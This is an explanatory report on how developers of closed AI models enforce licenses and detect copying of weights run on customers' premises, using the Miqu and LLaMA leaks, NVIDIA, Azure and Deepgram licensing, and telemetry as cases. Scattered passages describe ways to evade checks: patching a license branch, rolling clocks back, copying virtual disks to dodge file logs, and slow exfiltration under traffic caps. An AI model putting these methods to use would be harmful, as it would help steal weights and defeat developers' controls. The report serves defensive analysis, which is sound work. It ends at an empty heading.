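# License enforcement, telemetry and copy protection for proprietary AI models run on customers' own hardware

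## Closed models on customers' hardware and the 2024 Miqu leak

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model has many billions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer, who then can't cut off access or charge for use. So developers of closed models mostly keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send their questions over the internet.

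Some developers also sell on-premises deployment, in which the model runs on machines in the customer's own facility. A license sets terms such as how many people may use the model and on how many machines, but the developer can't directly see whether the customer follows them. Software companies have had this problem for decades and have responded with license keys, programs that report to the vendor, encryption, hidden marks and contractual inspections. AI developers have adopted many of these methods and added newer hardware that can hide data from a machine's own operator. However, vendors designed many of these tools to collect fees, not to detect that somebody has copied a model's weights. In January 2024, a model leaked from a customer of the French developer Mistral.

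### Why customers want a model on site

The main selling point is control of data. A bank or hospital that sends its records to a developer's servers has to trust the developer with them, and regulation may forbid sending them at all. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, tells customers that with a private deployment their data never leaves their environment and the model can run without any outside network connection. Cirrascale (2026), a cloud company that hosts such systems, says that buyers in regulated industries, higher education, defense, financial services and healthcare used to have to choose between controlling their data and using the best models.

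Customers have other reasons to run models on site. Cohere mentions regions where the public cloud lacks the necessary hardware. Samsung SDS runs Google's Gemini models on site to process manufacturing sensor data without the delay of a round trip to the cloud. Since June 2026, customers outside the United States have also worried about losing access to hosted models, a risk they avoid by keeping the weights on their own hardware. The US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut foreign nationals off from its most capable models, and Anthropic pulled them worldwide, as The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* recounts.

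Most of these reasons make enforcement harder. A customer who bought the model to keep all its data on site is unlikely to welcome a program that contacts the vendor every hour. Cohere's *Private deployments* page promises "zero access to the data you process", and a developer that keeps such a promise loses one way of noticing misuse.

### Three arrangements

"On-premises" covers three quite different things, and they differ in who can get at the weights.

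In the simplest arrangement, the developer gives the customer the files. Cohere's customers use a license ID as a password to download a container image, a package with the software and what it needs to run, and can then "re-tag and replicate this image anywhere you want". Cohere allows this because some customers run air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection, so someone has to carry the package in. Copying is therefore a normal installation step, and a log entry recording a copy is no sign of wrongdoing. Mistral AI has a similar arrangement, and its help page *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS* offers a self-hosted version of its office assistant that runs entirely in the customer's environment.

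A sealed appliance is a server that sits in the customer's building but is designed so that the customer can't read the model weights inside. It usually relies on confidential computing, which is a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from whoever operates the machine, and on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. The leading example is Google's on-site Gemini. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions, one fully disconnected on hardware that Google supplies and the other connected on hardware that the customer owns. Dell, whose servers can host Gemini, promotes confidential computing in its marketing.

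With a vendor-run rack, the customer supplies little more than floor space and power. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched a product of this kind called AI Factories in December 2025, and it installs and manages the machines. According to AWS (2025), only its own personnel may operate the equipment, and customers reach the models through the same consoles and interfaces as in its public cloud. AWS also works with outside developers to make their closed-weight models available there, and those developers are trusting AWS to guard their weights at least as much as they are trusting the customer.

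In the first case, the customer's administrators can therefore copy the weights as easily as any other large file, unless the vendor has encrypted them. With an appliance, they have the machine but can't get a readable copy of the weights if the seal holds. With a rack, they have no login to the underlying hosts and aren't supposed to touch the equipment, although it is on their premises.

### The Miqu leak

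According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files labelled "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models, on or about 28 January 2024. The same day, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, possibly the same person, posted a link to them. Second State, a software company that blogged about the leak, put the upload six days before Mistral's confirmation, which would make it 25 or 26 January.

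miqudev's repository, *miqu-1-70b*, holds three versions of the model, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three are quantized, meaning they store the weights at lower numerical precision to make the file smaller and the model easier to run. The "70b" in the name stands for 70 billion weights, which would fill about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The leaked files use roughly 2.9, 4.7 and 5.6 bits per weight. Quantization reduces quality, most of all in the smallest file, but it also makes a leaked model easier to carry, since any of the three files would fit on a cheap memory stick.

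The uploader explained almost nothing, so users tried to work out where the model came from using its name, prompt format and test scores. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, read the name as a possible contraction of "Mistral quantized". The model's page gave Mistral's format for prompts, meaning the pattern of markers that a model expects around a user's text. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, one user found that the model came right behind Mistral Medium, a closed model that Mistral had not released for download. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* summarizes other early tests, in which the model equaled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most cases, and beat every model except OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark.

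Each clue is weak alone, since anybody can borrow a name or a prompt format and two unrelated models can score alike. Together they were enough for a good guess at the developer, which proved correct. They did not show who had released the files. Some users suspected Mistral itself, which often released models without announcement and had put out Mixtral as a torrent, a file that users download from one another. Others suspected a rogue employee or a customer.

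Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, responded on X on 31 January. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, he said, Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster. It finished the main training on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B. Mensch also described the leaked version as quantized "and watermarked", and said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

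Mistral made no visible attempt to get the files taken down. Mensch suggested in a comment on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder saw no sign of a plan for removal. One user asked for the model to be removed in a thread on the same page titled *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from contributing. Most of the replies were jeers. Several people said that they already had the files or would upload them again if Hugging Face took them down, and one observed that Mistral did not seem to mind. About a year after the upload, miqudev's three files were still publicly downloadable.

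By then other people had built on the leaked weights. Someone had converted them back to a higher-precision format, which makes them easier to retrain but cannot restore the detail lost in quantization. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* is a further-trained version of that conversion. Its page describes the original as "allegedly an early mistral medium", which is more than Mensch had confirmed.

Mistral has not disclosed two facts about the leak that would be very useful to know, in Mensch's statement or in the coverage of it.

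The public record doesn't show exactly when Mistral learned of the leak. The company knew by the time of Mensch's post, three to six days after the upload. It may have known sooner, and the customer may even have told it before the files appeared, but there is no evidence in the record that it noticed before users of Hugging Face and 4chan did.

The watermark's role in tracing the leak is also unclear. The file had a watermark, and within days Mensch, the chief executive, said that a customer's employee was behind the leak, but his post did not connect the two. He did not specify whether the watermark was the same in every copy, which would prove only that the model was Mistral's, or was a customer mark, a hidden change to one customer's copy that identifies that customer. Mistral could also have traced the leak without a watermark. The customer or the employee could have admitted it, or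 Mistral might have found out by telephoning the "few selected customers" who had been given the model. Mistral may have delivered the files already quantized, or the employee may have quantized them, which affects whether any mark was still readable. The Miqu leak is therefore evidence that a developer can trace a leak to a customer within a week, but hardly any evidence about how.

### LLaMA, and the leaks that stay private

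Meta had a similar leak a year earlier. On 24 February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, a 4chan member uploaded the model there as a torrent, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

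The recipients were approved researchers, not paying customers, but they too had been given the model files, and the leak took the same route. The companies reacted in opposite ways. Meta filed takedown requests, including one with the code-sharing site GitHub that called the copy an "unauthorized distribution". It did not publicly name a source, and told Vice only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent a US Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against public release, and what it had done since to track where the model went. The number of recipients may explain part of the contrast with Mistral, since a company can find the source by elimination when it has a few customers but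 not when it has a long list of approved researchers.

In both cases, the leakers also put the files where thousands of people would download them, test them and argue about where they came from. If the employee of Mistral's customer had instead given the 41.4-gigabyte file to a friend at a competing firm, there would have been no repository, no benchmark scores and no post by Mensch, and the public would have seen no sign of a leak. Known leaks are therefore a biased sample. They over-represent people who wanted attention or wanted the model to be free for all, and under-represent people who wanted an advantage from having it, because they have reason to keep quiet. One cannot estimate the number of private leaks from these two public ones, or conclude that it is small.

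The number of people with access gives some reason to think the risk of a leak is not zero. When people without permission got into Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, as saying "It was bound to happen." Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access. This argument does not apply directly to weights, because the report concerned access to a model. Thousands of employees may use a model on their company's servers while only a handful of administrators can read the disk that holds it, though even that is more people than the developer can monitor.

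### Four ways a copy comes about

"Copying the model" can mean at least four events, which differ in who knows about the copying and who would want to tell the developer.

Over-deployment means that the customer runs more copies, or serves more users, than its license allows. The developer loses revenue, but the weights stay secret because they never leave the customer's organization. Often nobody intends any harm. For example, a team clones a server for testing, finds it useful, and two years later is using it to serve a department that the license doesn't cover.

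Mensch described a leak by an employee, in which one person working for the customer takes a copy out against the customer's wishes. The customer is then also a victim, and if it discovers the leak, it could be the developer's best source of information. But it may not discover the leak, since the employee could be one of the few people with legitimate access to the files, whose job includes reading them.

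In a deliberate transfer, the customer itself passes the weights on, perhaps to an affiliate, a partner or a government. This is the hardest case to detect, because the customer owns the machines, the network and the logs, and has a reason to hide any records of the transfer.

The last is theft from the customer by an outsider, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the customer's network. The developer's security then matters less than the customer's. An honest customer that notices the break-in has reason to report it but may keep quiet out of embarrassment. Mistral AI (2026) now tries to address this in its terms for models on customers' machines, which require the customer to give notice immediately of any suspected or actual disclosure of the weights. Such a clause works only if the customer knows of the disclosure and is willing to report it, so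 it does not help with a theft the customer has missed or a transfer the customer is making deliberately.

LLaMA does not fit any of these exactly, since Meta never said whether an approved researcher passed the files on or someone obtained them under false pretenses. It most resembles the leak by a customer's employee, with the research program taking the place of the customer.

### Where the evidence could come from

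Copying a model's weights does not change the original file. The model gives the same answers, and any license check continues to pass. A developer could therefore inspect the customer's entire installation, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether a second copy exists elsewhere.

That leaves four places to look. The first is the act of copying, which may leave a trace such as an unusual read of a very large file or 40 gigabytes of outgoing traffic when the network is normally quiet. When the customer holds the model files, these traces are in the customer's systems, and the developer sees them only if the customer shares them. Copying to a memory stick produces no network traffic, and as Cohere's instructions illustrate, an authorized copy and an illicit one can look identical.

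A vendor may detect a copied model if the second installation contacts the vendor's license server, because the same customer then appears in two places. This can catch a careless department that deploys more copies than its license allows. Someone who steals a model will more likely run it with different software or on a machine with no connection to the vendor, and raw weights cannot send messages on their own.

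A leaked copy may later appear on a public site, as Miqu and LLaMA did, or behind someone else's product. A watermark or similarity to the original model can then help establish whose model it is. But this evidence is available only after the damage is done, and only if whoever holds the copy gives other people access to it.

Finally, sealed appliances may provide proof that nobody could have read the weights. Unlike the other kinds of evidence, this does not involve looking for copying. If the hardware keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected processor, and an attestation shows that the right software was running there throughout, the developer can infer that no usable copy exists. This inference is only as reliable as the seal, because a flaw in the processor would let someone copy the weights without changing the attestations.

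### What silence is worth

Suppose that a developer has some mechanism in place and it raises no alert. How much should that reassure anyone? It depends on how likely the mechanism was to raise an alert if there had been something to find, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

P(copied | no alert) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the prior probability of copying, estimated before seeing whether the mechanism has raised an alert. The detection rate d is the probability of an alert when copying has taken place. The false-alarm rate f is the probability of an alert when it has not, for example when a customer moves its servers to a new building and this triggers the license check.

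Suppose there are 10,000 customers and p is 5%, so that 500 of them have had the weights copied and 9,500 have not. If f is 1%, 9,405 of the innocent installations produce no alert. A poor mechanism, with d at 10%, catches 50 of the copies and misses 450. Of the 9,855 customers with no alert, 450, or 4.6%, have a copy in the wrong hands, so months without an alert have barely lowered the developer's estimate from 5%. The figure would fall to 2.6% if d were 50%, and to 0.5% if d were 90%.

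When d equals f, the mechanism is as likely to go off for an innocent customer as for a guilty one, so silence is no evidence either way. If d is less than f, silence makes copying very slightly more probable.

The 5% is only an illustration. The public record is biased toward published leaks, so nobody can take a better figure from it. The conclusion about weak mechanisms does not depend much on the figure, because a low detection rate barely changes the developer's estimate, whatever it was at the start.

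A developer also has more than one customer, and one leaked copy is enough, so a low risk at each installation can still add up to a high risk for the model. If each of 40 customers independently has a 4.6% chance of having had the weights copied after a quiet year, the chance that at least one has is about 85%. At 0.5% each, it is about 19%.

The detection rate d depends on the type of violation. If Mistral relied entirely on spotting its models in public, its detection rate for leaks was the share of leakers who publish multiplied by the chance that somebody recognizes the model, and its rate for over-deployment was close to zero. A license server may catch many cloned test machines but almost no deliberate transfers. With such a server, a year without detected violations can be decent evidence that a customer is paying for what it uses, but almost no evidence that the weights are still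 only where the developer sent them.

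## License keys and phone-home checks

A license check is code that a vendor builds into its program to look for proof that the customer may run the program. If the code finds no proof, the program stops or slows down. When the proof has to come from the vendor's server, the program's request for it is called a phone-home check.

### From license file to refusal

A license file lists what the customer has bought and when the license expires. The license for Speechmatics' speech-recognition appliance, for example, has an expiry date and codes for the modes and languages the customer may use. Anyone can open such a file and type in a later date, so vendors sign their license files. The vendor computes a signature from the file's contents and a secret key. The program contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't make one. If the customer changes a single character, the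 signature no longer matches and the program rejects the file.

A signature doesn't prevent copying, though. A customer with one valid license could install the program on ten machines and put the same license file on each. The traditional remedy is hardware binding. The vendor writes an identifier of the customer's machine into the license before signing it, and the program checks whether that identifier matches the machine it is running on. A common identifier is the MAC address, a number that identifies a network card. Customers using the license server that the chipmaker NVIDIA retired in July 2023 looked up the server's MAC address before they registered the server and downloaded their license files.

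Hardware binding causes trouble for honest customers when they replace a broken network card or move to a new server. It also works poorly on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, because an administrator can usually give its simulated network card any MAC address.

Many vendors therefore sell a pool of floating licenses. A license server holds, say, fifty of them, and each machine borrows one when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. If all fifty are in use, the server refuses the next machine. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* shows logs in which the message for an exhausted pool is "Insufficient count for the requested feature." Each loan has a time limit, so the machine has to keep renewing it, and this renewal is the periodic check. In the software version the guide covers, a loan lasts one day by default, and customers can set anything from ten minutes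 to a week.

Who runs the license server can determine whether the vendor receives the periodic checks. NVIDIA offers a hosted service on its own licensing portal and an appliance that customers install in their data centers. The appliance is "fully disconnected" from the portal, so the customer downloads licenses from the portal and uploads them by hand. The periodic check then goes between the customer's own machines, and NVIDIA doesn't receive it.

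Networks and servers fail, and a hospital is unlikely to buy a transcription system that stops working whenever the vendor's license server does. So the vendor sets a grace period, during which the program keeps running without a response from the server. A longer grace period makes the product more reliable, but it also lets someone who cuts the connection on purpose keep using the program for longer.

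### Azure, Deepgram and NVIDIA

Microsoft's Azure AI containers let customers run proprietary models on their own machines for jobs such as reading documents, translating text and transcribing speech. To start a container, the customer accepts the license and supplies an API key (a password that identifies the account) and the address of a billing server. According to Microsoft's *Install and run containers*, as it stood in June 2025, the container reports usage about every 10 to 15 minutes. If it can't connect, it tries ten times at the same interval and then stops serving requests, though it keeps running. This allows 100 to 150 minutes offline, counting from the last successful report.

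The customer has no right to those two hours. Microsoft gave no figure in December 2025 when asked how long a container can operate without a connection. It said only that the containers "are not licensed to run without being connected to Azure for metering".

The same page has an example of the message a container sends, which contains the container's type, version and ID, the name of a meter, a quantity, and the time. Microsoft says the container sends no customer data with it. The possible results include a valid key, an invalid key, a key for the wrong kind of service, and an account that lacks approval for that container. Another result, "OutOfQuota", is ambiguous. On this page it means that the customer has used up its allowance, but the installation page treats it as a sign that the container isn't reaching the billing server.

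Deepgram, which sells speech recognition, also lets customers host its models. Its *License Proxy* describes "small, regular messages" that verify the account's license is valid, but does not give the interval between them. No audio or transcripts leave the site, and Deepgram's servers never open a connection into the customer's network.

For production use, Deepgram recommends a license proxy, a small program on the customer's network that collects license requests from all the other Deepgram components, passes them on and stores the last answer. While the proxy can reach Deepgram's server, its status is "Connected". If it loses contact, the status changes to "TrustBased" and the proxy replies with the stored answer for a "pre-configured amount of time". Deepgram doesn't state how long this is, but customers can query the proxy to find out when the period ends. After that the status is "Failed",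 and components that can't get a license shut down. A new proxy has no stored answer, so it needs to reach Deepgram's server to start. A customer who removes the old proxy during an outage can therefore lose the whole service, so Deepgram advises starting the new one first.

Customers like the proxy because it lets them block every other machine from the internet. The drawback for Deepgram is that all the license messages come from one or two machines, however many speech engines are running behind them. Some of those engines may belong to another organization, because Deepgram lets customers build its software into products they sell and relay their buyers' license traffic.

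NVIDIA's system licenses virtual GPUs, which are shares of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. A virtual machine borrows a license when it boots. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a machine that can't get one runs at full speed for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that loses contact with the license server after getting a license keeps full performance for seven days by default. Either machine returns to full speed as soon as it obtains a license. NVIDIA's older guide gives a harsher schedule for its graphics products. The software caps an unlicensed machine at 15 frames per second after 20 minutes and at 3 after a day, when CUDA, the interface through which AI programs use the chip, also stops working.

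### A cloned virtual machine

If a team clones a licensed virtual machine to test an upgrade, the clone has everything on the original's disk, including the program, the weights and the license settings.

NVIDIA's licensing system often treats a cloned machine like any other new machine. Large customers create their machines from a master image, and NVIDIA lets them include a client configuration token in it, a file that machines use to find the license server and request a license. Every machine made from the image has the same token, so the token can't distinguish a clone from its original. The virtualization software normally gives the clone a new MAC address, and the license server treats it as another machine and issues another license from the pool. If the pool is empty, the clone doesn't get a license, so the system prevents over-deployment without anyone having to detect it.

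The clone may keep the original's MAC address, for instance because the administrator copied the machine to a separate network where the two addresses don't collide. The server then receives requests from two machines under one identity. It can treat them as one machine that has restarted and renew the same license, which lets the customer run two copies for the price of one, or it can treat them as two machines and refuse one of them.

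The machine's identity alone isn't enough to detect a clone. Two requests within a minute from distant network addresses are suspicious. A stronger method is for the server to put a new random number in every reply and require that number in the next request. The original and the clone start with the same number, so once one of them has called and received a new number, the other sends one that has already been used. A used number means either that there are two machines or that somebody restored one machine from a backup. If there are two, this method doesn't show which is the clone.

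Other innocent events can also make the license count wrong. According to NVIDIA's guide, if a virtual machine crashes without returning its license and restarts after a change to its network settings, the license server may identify it by a different MAC address and issue a second license. NVIDIA (2025) notes that licenses from machines that don't shut down cleanly stay checked out for seven days, which can use up the whole pool in automated test environments. Pascal, an administrator posting on VMware's user forum, reported oversubscribed licenses and duplicate machine names on an NVIDIA license server and asked which settings would release licenses at shutdown.

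A vendor that treated every duplicate as piracy would accuse many honest customers. A duplicate that persists for weeks while both machines are busy is much better evidence. But if the license server is an appliance in the customer's own data center, only the customer's administrators see the duplicate.

Azure's metering avoids most of this problem. A cloned container reports its usage under the same API key as the original, and Microsoft bills for each container instance that processes documents, so a customer who clones a container is billed more.

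### A copied weight file

Now suppose that an administrator leaves the virtual machine alone and copies only the weight file, in a form that other programs can read.

Running a model requires the weights, a description of how they fit together (the number and type of layers, for example), and inference software to do the arithmetic. That software need not come from the vendor. Several free programs read the common file formats, and many models are similar enough in structure that one program can run them all. The administrator takes the file home, loads it into one of these programs and starts asking questions. The program contains no license check, because its developers had no reason to include one, and it sends no data to the vendor.

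Meanwhile, the licensed installation at work keeps renewing its license as before, so the vendor can't detect the theft from its records. Much the same happened after the Miqu leak, when people ran, tested and retrained the model without any software from Mistral.

The license check is code, so it has an effect only when somebody runs the program that contains it. Weights contain no instructions, so the check controls their use only as long as people have no other way to run them.

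An unusual model gives the copier more work. If no free program supports its structure, the copier can write the missing code, or take the vendor's program as well and disable the check. To disable it, the copier finds the point where the program either continues or stops, and changes the code so that it always continues. The copier owns the machine and can keep trying until this works. A private file format also slows the copier down, because they have to work out how to read it. Deepgram's customers, for example, download its models as .dg files and put them on their own storage, according to instructions from Cerebrium, a cloud platform that supports Deepgram. Encryption can make the file useless without a key.

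Microsoft lets people download even restricted-preview containers without logging in, and requires approval only to run them. This is consistent with controlling access when the container runs. In the disconnected version, Microsoft reinforces that control by using the license file as a key to decrypt certain files in the container.

NVIDIA does less to protect the models it includes with its AI Enterprise subscription. A 2024 copy of its licensing guide lists "unencrypted pretrained models" among the subscriber-only features. Customers need the license system only for the virtual-GPU drivers, according to the *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide*. A subscriber's employee could copy one of those models to a machine with an ordinary graphics card and run it without a license server.

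### Licenses for air-gapped sites

An air-gapped machine can't phone home, so vendors fall back on expiry dates and on usage files that the customer carries out by hand.

Microsoft restricts its disconnected containers to strategic customers and partners that have a reason to be offline, such as a remote site or a rule against sending any data to the cloud. Customers pay for a calendar year in advance. They download a license file and, according to Microsoft, must supply it every time the container runs, along with a folder where the container can write usage records. They can get monthly totals from these records. The licenses expire, and in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Ghosh (2024) asked Microsoft's support forum how to extend one for someone else.

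Paying in advance removes much of the need for a check, because an unreported request costs Microsoft less than it would under pay-as-you-go billing. Cartesia, which sells speech models, relies more on the usage file. Its *Air-Gapped Deployments* describes an offline license that replaces live authentication and a usage log that the customer exports for billing. The log contains no transcripts, which customers can confirm by opening it. Its weakness as evidence is that the customer stores and delivers it. If someone clones the whole installation, the original will still produce a correct log of its own usage, but Cartesia won't receive the clone's log.

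NVIDIA's procedure is largely manual. An administrator copies the ID of the license appliance, types it into NVIDIA's portal from a connected computer, downloads a license file and carries it back. The file is valid for up to three years from the download. For machines that cannot reach even a local license server, NVIDIA offers node-locked licenses, which each machine reads from a file on its own disk.

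NVIDIA has loosened one of these time limits and tightened another. Client configuration tokens lasted 30 days in the first release of the license system, six months in the next and 12 years after that. Version 4.0 lets customers with their own appliance create tokens that never expire. Release 3.4 introduced the three-year limit on license files for the appliance as a change in security policy. Long-lived tokens are convenient for anyone who maintains thousands of machines, and they do limited harm if the pool of licenses behind them still expires.

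An expiry date only works if the clock is right, and the customer controls the clock. NVIDIA rejects a license request if the clocks on the client and the license server differ by more than ten minutes, which is meant to stop customers from winding the clock back. This is a good defense when NVIDIA owns the server, but at an air-gapped site the customer owns both machines and could set both clocks back together, and the check would pass. A program can also record the latest clock reading and stop if the clock goes backward, but restoring an old snapshot of the virtual machine erases that record.

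The most important thing a vendor loses at an air-gapped site may be the ability to cut the customer off. If a vendor learns of a breach at a connected site, it can cancel the license. Even if the customer disconnects from the network, the software will run for at most another two and a half hours, if Azure's ten connection attempts are typical. At an air-gapped site with a new three-year license, the vendor may have to wait three years for the license to expire, or ask the customer to delete the license file.

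### Honest overuse and leaks

The vendors mostly present these systems as a way to get paid. Microsoft advertises simple per-transaction billing for its containers, as in the cloud, and Deepgram describes its messages as a check that the account has a valid license. The systems work well for that purpose. A company that bought fifty licenses and now needs seventy finds out when the fifty-first machine fails to get one, and it buys more without the vendor having to accuse it of overuse. A customer who stops paying loses the service. Sending usage counts also gives up little privacy, so customers accept it far more easily than giving the vendor a login to their servers.

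Even for payment, license checks have gaps. One NVIDIA product, which streams applications to many users at once, requires a license for each concurrent user, but the software enforces only one license and the contract covers the rest. For some other deployments, NVIDIA relies on the contract alone, and its status command shows the product as licensed even though no machine has checked out a license. Tracking also works only if customers run the tracking software, and the US Navy did not use one license tracker as it had agreed to.

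These systems help with leaks in a few situations. A careless thief might copy an entire Azure container with its API key and run it on a connected machine. The copy's usage would then appear on the customer's bill, and if the customer noticed and cancelled the key, the copy would stop working. License pools also discourage customers from leaving forgotten clones around. This lowers the chance of a leak somewhat, because each clone is another disk from which someone could take the weights, but it doesn't help detect one.

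Phone-home checks almost never detect a thief who takes readable weights and runs them elsewhere. Even if one thief in fifty used the vendor's program on a connected machine, and the vendor noticed half of these cases, the detection rate would be only 1%. If crashes, restored backups and server moves also trigger alerts for 1% of innocent customers, an alert is equally likely with or without a theft, so neither an alert nor a year without one should change the vendor's estimate of whether someone has copied the weights.

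## Usage telemetry and metering

A license check only has to establish whether the software may run. Many AI products also send telemetry to their vendor, recording how the software is operating or how much people use it. Metering is telemetry that counts use for billing. The unit is often the token, a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes.

The telemetry records that vendors usually receive are the ones least likely to show that somebody has copied a model, even though telemetry runs all the time.

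| Record | Example | Who holds it on premises | Could it show someone copying the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing counts | Tokens processed per day | Customer and vendor | No, only hint at it |
| Machine health and location | Temperature, errors, country | Customer, and vendor if the customer opts in | Only if someone moves the whole machine |
| Prompts and outputs | Staff questions and the model's answers | Customer | Hardly ever, because copying a file needs no prompt |
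| Customer's own system logs | Files opened, bytes sent out | Customer | Yes, if the logging covers the route the copier takes |

### A count of tokens

Suppose a customer has one server that can process 2,000 tokens a second, or at most 172.8 million a day. On a normal working day the staff use 120 million tokens, and the server reports this number to the vendor. An administrator then copies the weights to a second server and runs them with free software that reports nothing.

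If 40% of the existing work moves to the second server, the reported count falls from 120 million to 72 million. The vendor will probably notice the drop but can't tell what caused it. The staff may be on holiday, a department may have switched to a rival product, or the meter may be broken. The vendor's sales team would most likely conclude that the customer was losing interest.

A smaller diversion is harder to detect. If the daily count typically varies by 18 million tokens in either direction, nobody will notice 6 million missing on a given day. Averaging over a month of working days reduces the random variation to about 4 million, but the vendor then sees only that the customer's recorded usage has fallen by 5%, which is an ordinary change.

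The administrator might instead use the second server to meet new demand, such as from a subsidiary that never had access to the model. The original server still processes 120 million tokens a day, so the count doesn't change. The count also stays the same if the administrator gives the weights to a competitor, because the competitor processes its tokens on its own machines. The count is therefore least informative about leaks, the most harmful kind of copying for the developer.

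Usage counts are better at catching copies that report to the vendor. If the license covers one server and the vendor receives reports of 200 million tokens a day, the customer is running either a second server or faster hardware than the vendor assumed. The vendor can ask the customer which it is and bill accordingly.

### File access and outgoing traffic

The customer's own systems can record the copying of a model's weights. Linux, the operating system on most AI servers, can log each time a program opens a chosen file, along with the user's account and the time. The software that runs a model usually reads the weights when it starts and then works from memory. On a stable server the file may therefore go unread for weeks, so a read at two in the morning from an administrator's personal account would stand out.

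Backup programs and virus scanners also read large files, so somebody has to know which reads are routine. An administrator can avoid the server's log by copying its entire virtual disk from the storage system underneath, because this doesn't open the file inside the server. Someone with full rights on the machine can also switch off logging or delete entries, unless the company sends each entry straight to another machine that this person doesn't control.

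Network equipment can count the bytes each machine sends and record where they go, even when encryption hides the content. This works well for detecting weight theft because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. At about four bytes per token, the server in the example would produce 0.7 gigabytes of text a day running at full speed. The 41.4-gigabyte file from the Miqu leak is as large as two months of that output. Sending it over a one-gigabit connection would take five and a half minutes, at more than 15,000 times the rate of the server's text output, so even a crude alarm should catch it.

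A patient thief could send the model file at 0.7 gigabytes a day, which would only double the server's traffic. The transfer would take 60 days, or 200 days for the full-precision version of about 140 gigabytes. A company can put a hard cap on the server's outgoing traffic, which forces the thief to go slowly and gives the company months to notice. All this assumes the server sends only text. A large file is much easier to hide if the server also produces images or shares its connection with other systems. Network logs also can't be used to detect someone copying the file to a memory stick.

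The customer holds these logs, so the developer learns of a copy only if the logs recorded it, someone at the customer checked them, and the customer told the developer. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the developer detects 12.5% of copies. A customer that is itself passing on the weights is very unlikely to tell the developer, so the detection rate in that case is close to zero.

### What NVIDIA's software sends

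NVIDIA's NIM product packages a model with the software that runs it. In its documentation for one NIM package, NVIDIA describes the telemetry as "minimal, anonymous metadata, such as hardware type and NIM version". The company says it collects no user data, inputs or results, and uses the telemetry to fix compatibility problems and decide what to optimize. Customers don't have to take part.

NVIDIA's terms allow somewhat more. Under a clause recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the information collected when a NIM customer enables telemetry includes microservice settings, usage data and the hardware environment. "Usage data" could well include request counts, so a cautious customer should read the terms as well as the product page.

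NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy* describes telemetry in the NeMo Platform, a set of tools for building AI systems. The telemetry is anonymous and optional, and it excludes prompts, outputs, passwords and file contents. Customers could easily miss that opting out doesn't affect data collection by any model service they have connected separately. A company can therefore turn off NeMo's telemetry and still be sending its prompts to a hosted model.

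Neither kind of record would help a developer much. They don't include file access, and if they are really anonymous, even a suspicious entry wouldn't identify the customer.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service is for operators who manage their own data centers. A small program on each machine streams data about the graphics chips to NVIDIA's cloud, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. The data includes performance, temperature and power use, according to NVIDIA's announcement, and also configuration and errors, according to PC Guide. NVIDIA is releasing the program's source code so that customers can check what it does.

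The service can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, according to PC Guide, which cites Reuters. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by adding a delay, but can't make it seem nearer. The estimate is about as accurate as one based on an internet address, and NVIDIA told Wccftech that the technology indicates the country.

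The location feature is aimed at chip smuggling, though Tom's Hardware points out that the software is opt-in, which may limit its use against smugglers. It is also limited against weight theft, because it tracks chips and a thief can run stolen weights on other chips. If a missing server's chips reappeared in another country, the operator would have good reason to worry about what was on its disks, but the feature would not detect an employee copying the weights to a memory stick.

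### Why customers refuse

The most obvious objection to telemetry is confidentiality, since many customers run the model on site to keep their prompts from the vendor. Usage counts alone are much less sensitive but can still reveal confidential activity. A bank whose usage triples over one weekend may be working on a deal, and a rise in an army's usage might indicate a coming operation. Some customers may therefore refuse even metering.

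Telemetry also raises concerns about sovereignty. A government ministry may want its data and systems to be subject only to its own country's laws. Sending telemetry to an American vendor creates records in the United States that American courts or agencies could demand, even if their contents are harmless. Location data is especially sensitive because the US government restricts where advanced chips may go.

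Customers also fear remote shutdown. The connection that sends telemetry can also carry commands if the vendor has built the software to accept them, and a vendor that uses a license server can already end a customer's service by not renewing the license. Anthropic's withdrawal of its most capable models in June 2026 showed customers abroad the wider risk of losing access. Wccftech reported that NVIDIA had confirmed its fleet service has no kill switch. Publishing the source code lets customers verify that the program doesn't accept a shutdown command, though they still can't verify what NVIDIA does with the data it receives.

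### Anthropic and the Pentagon

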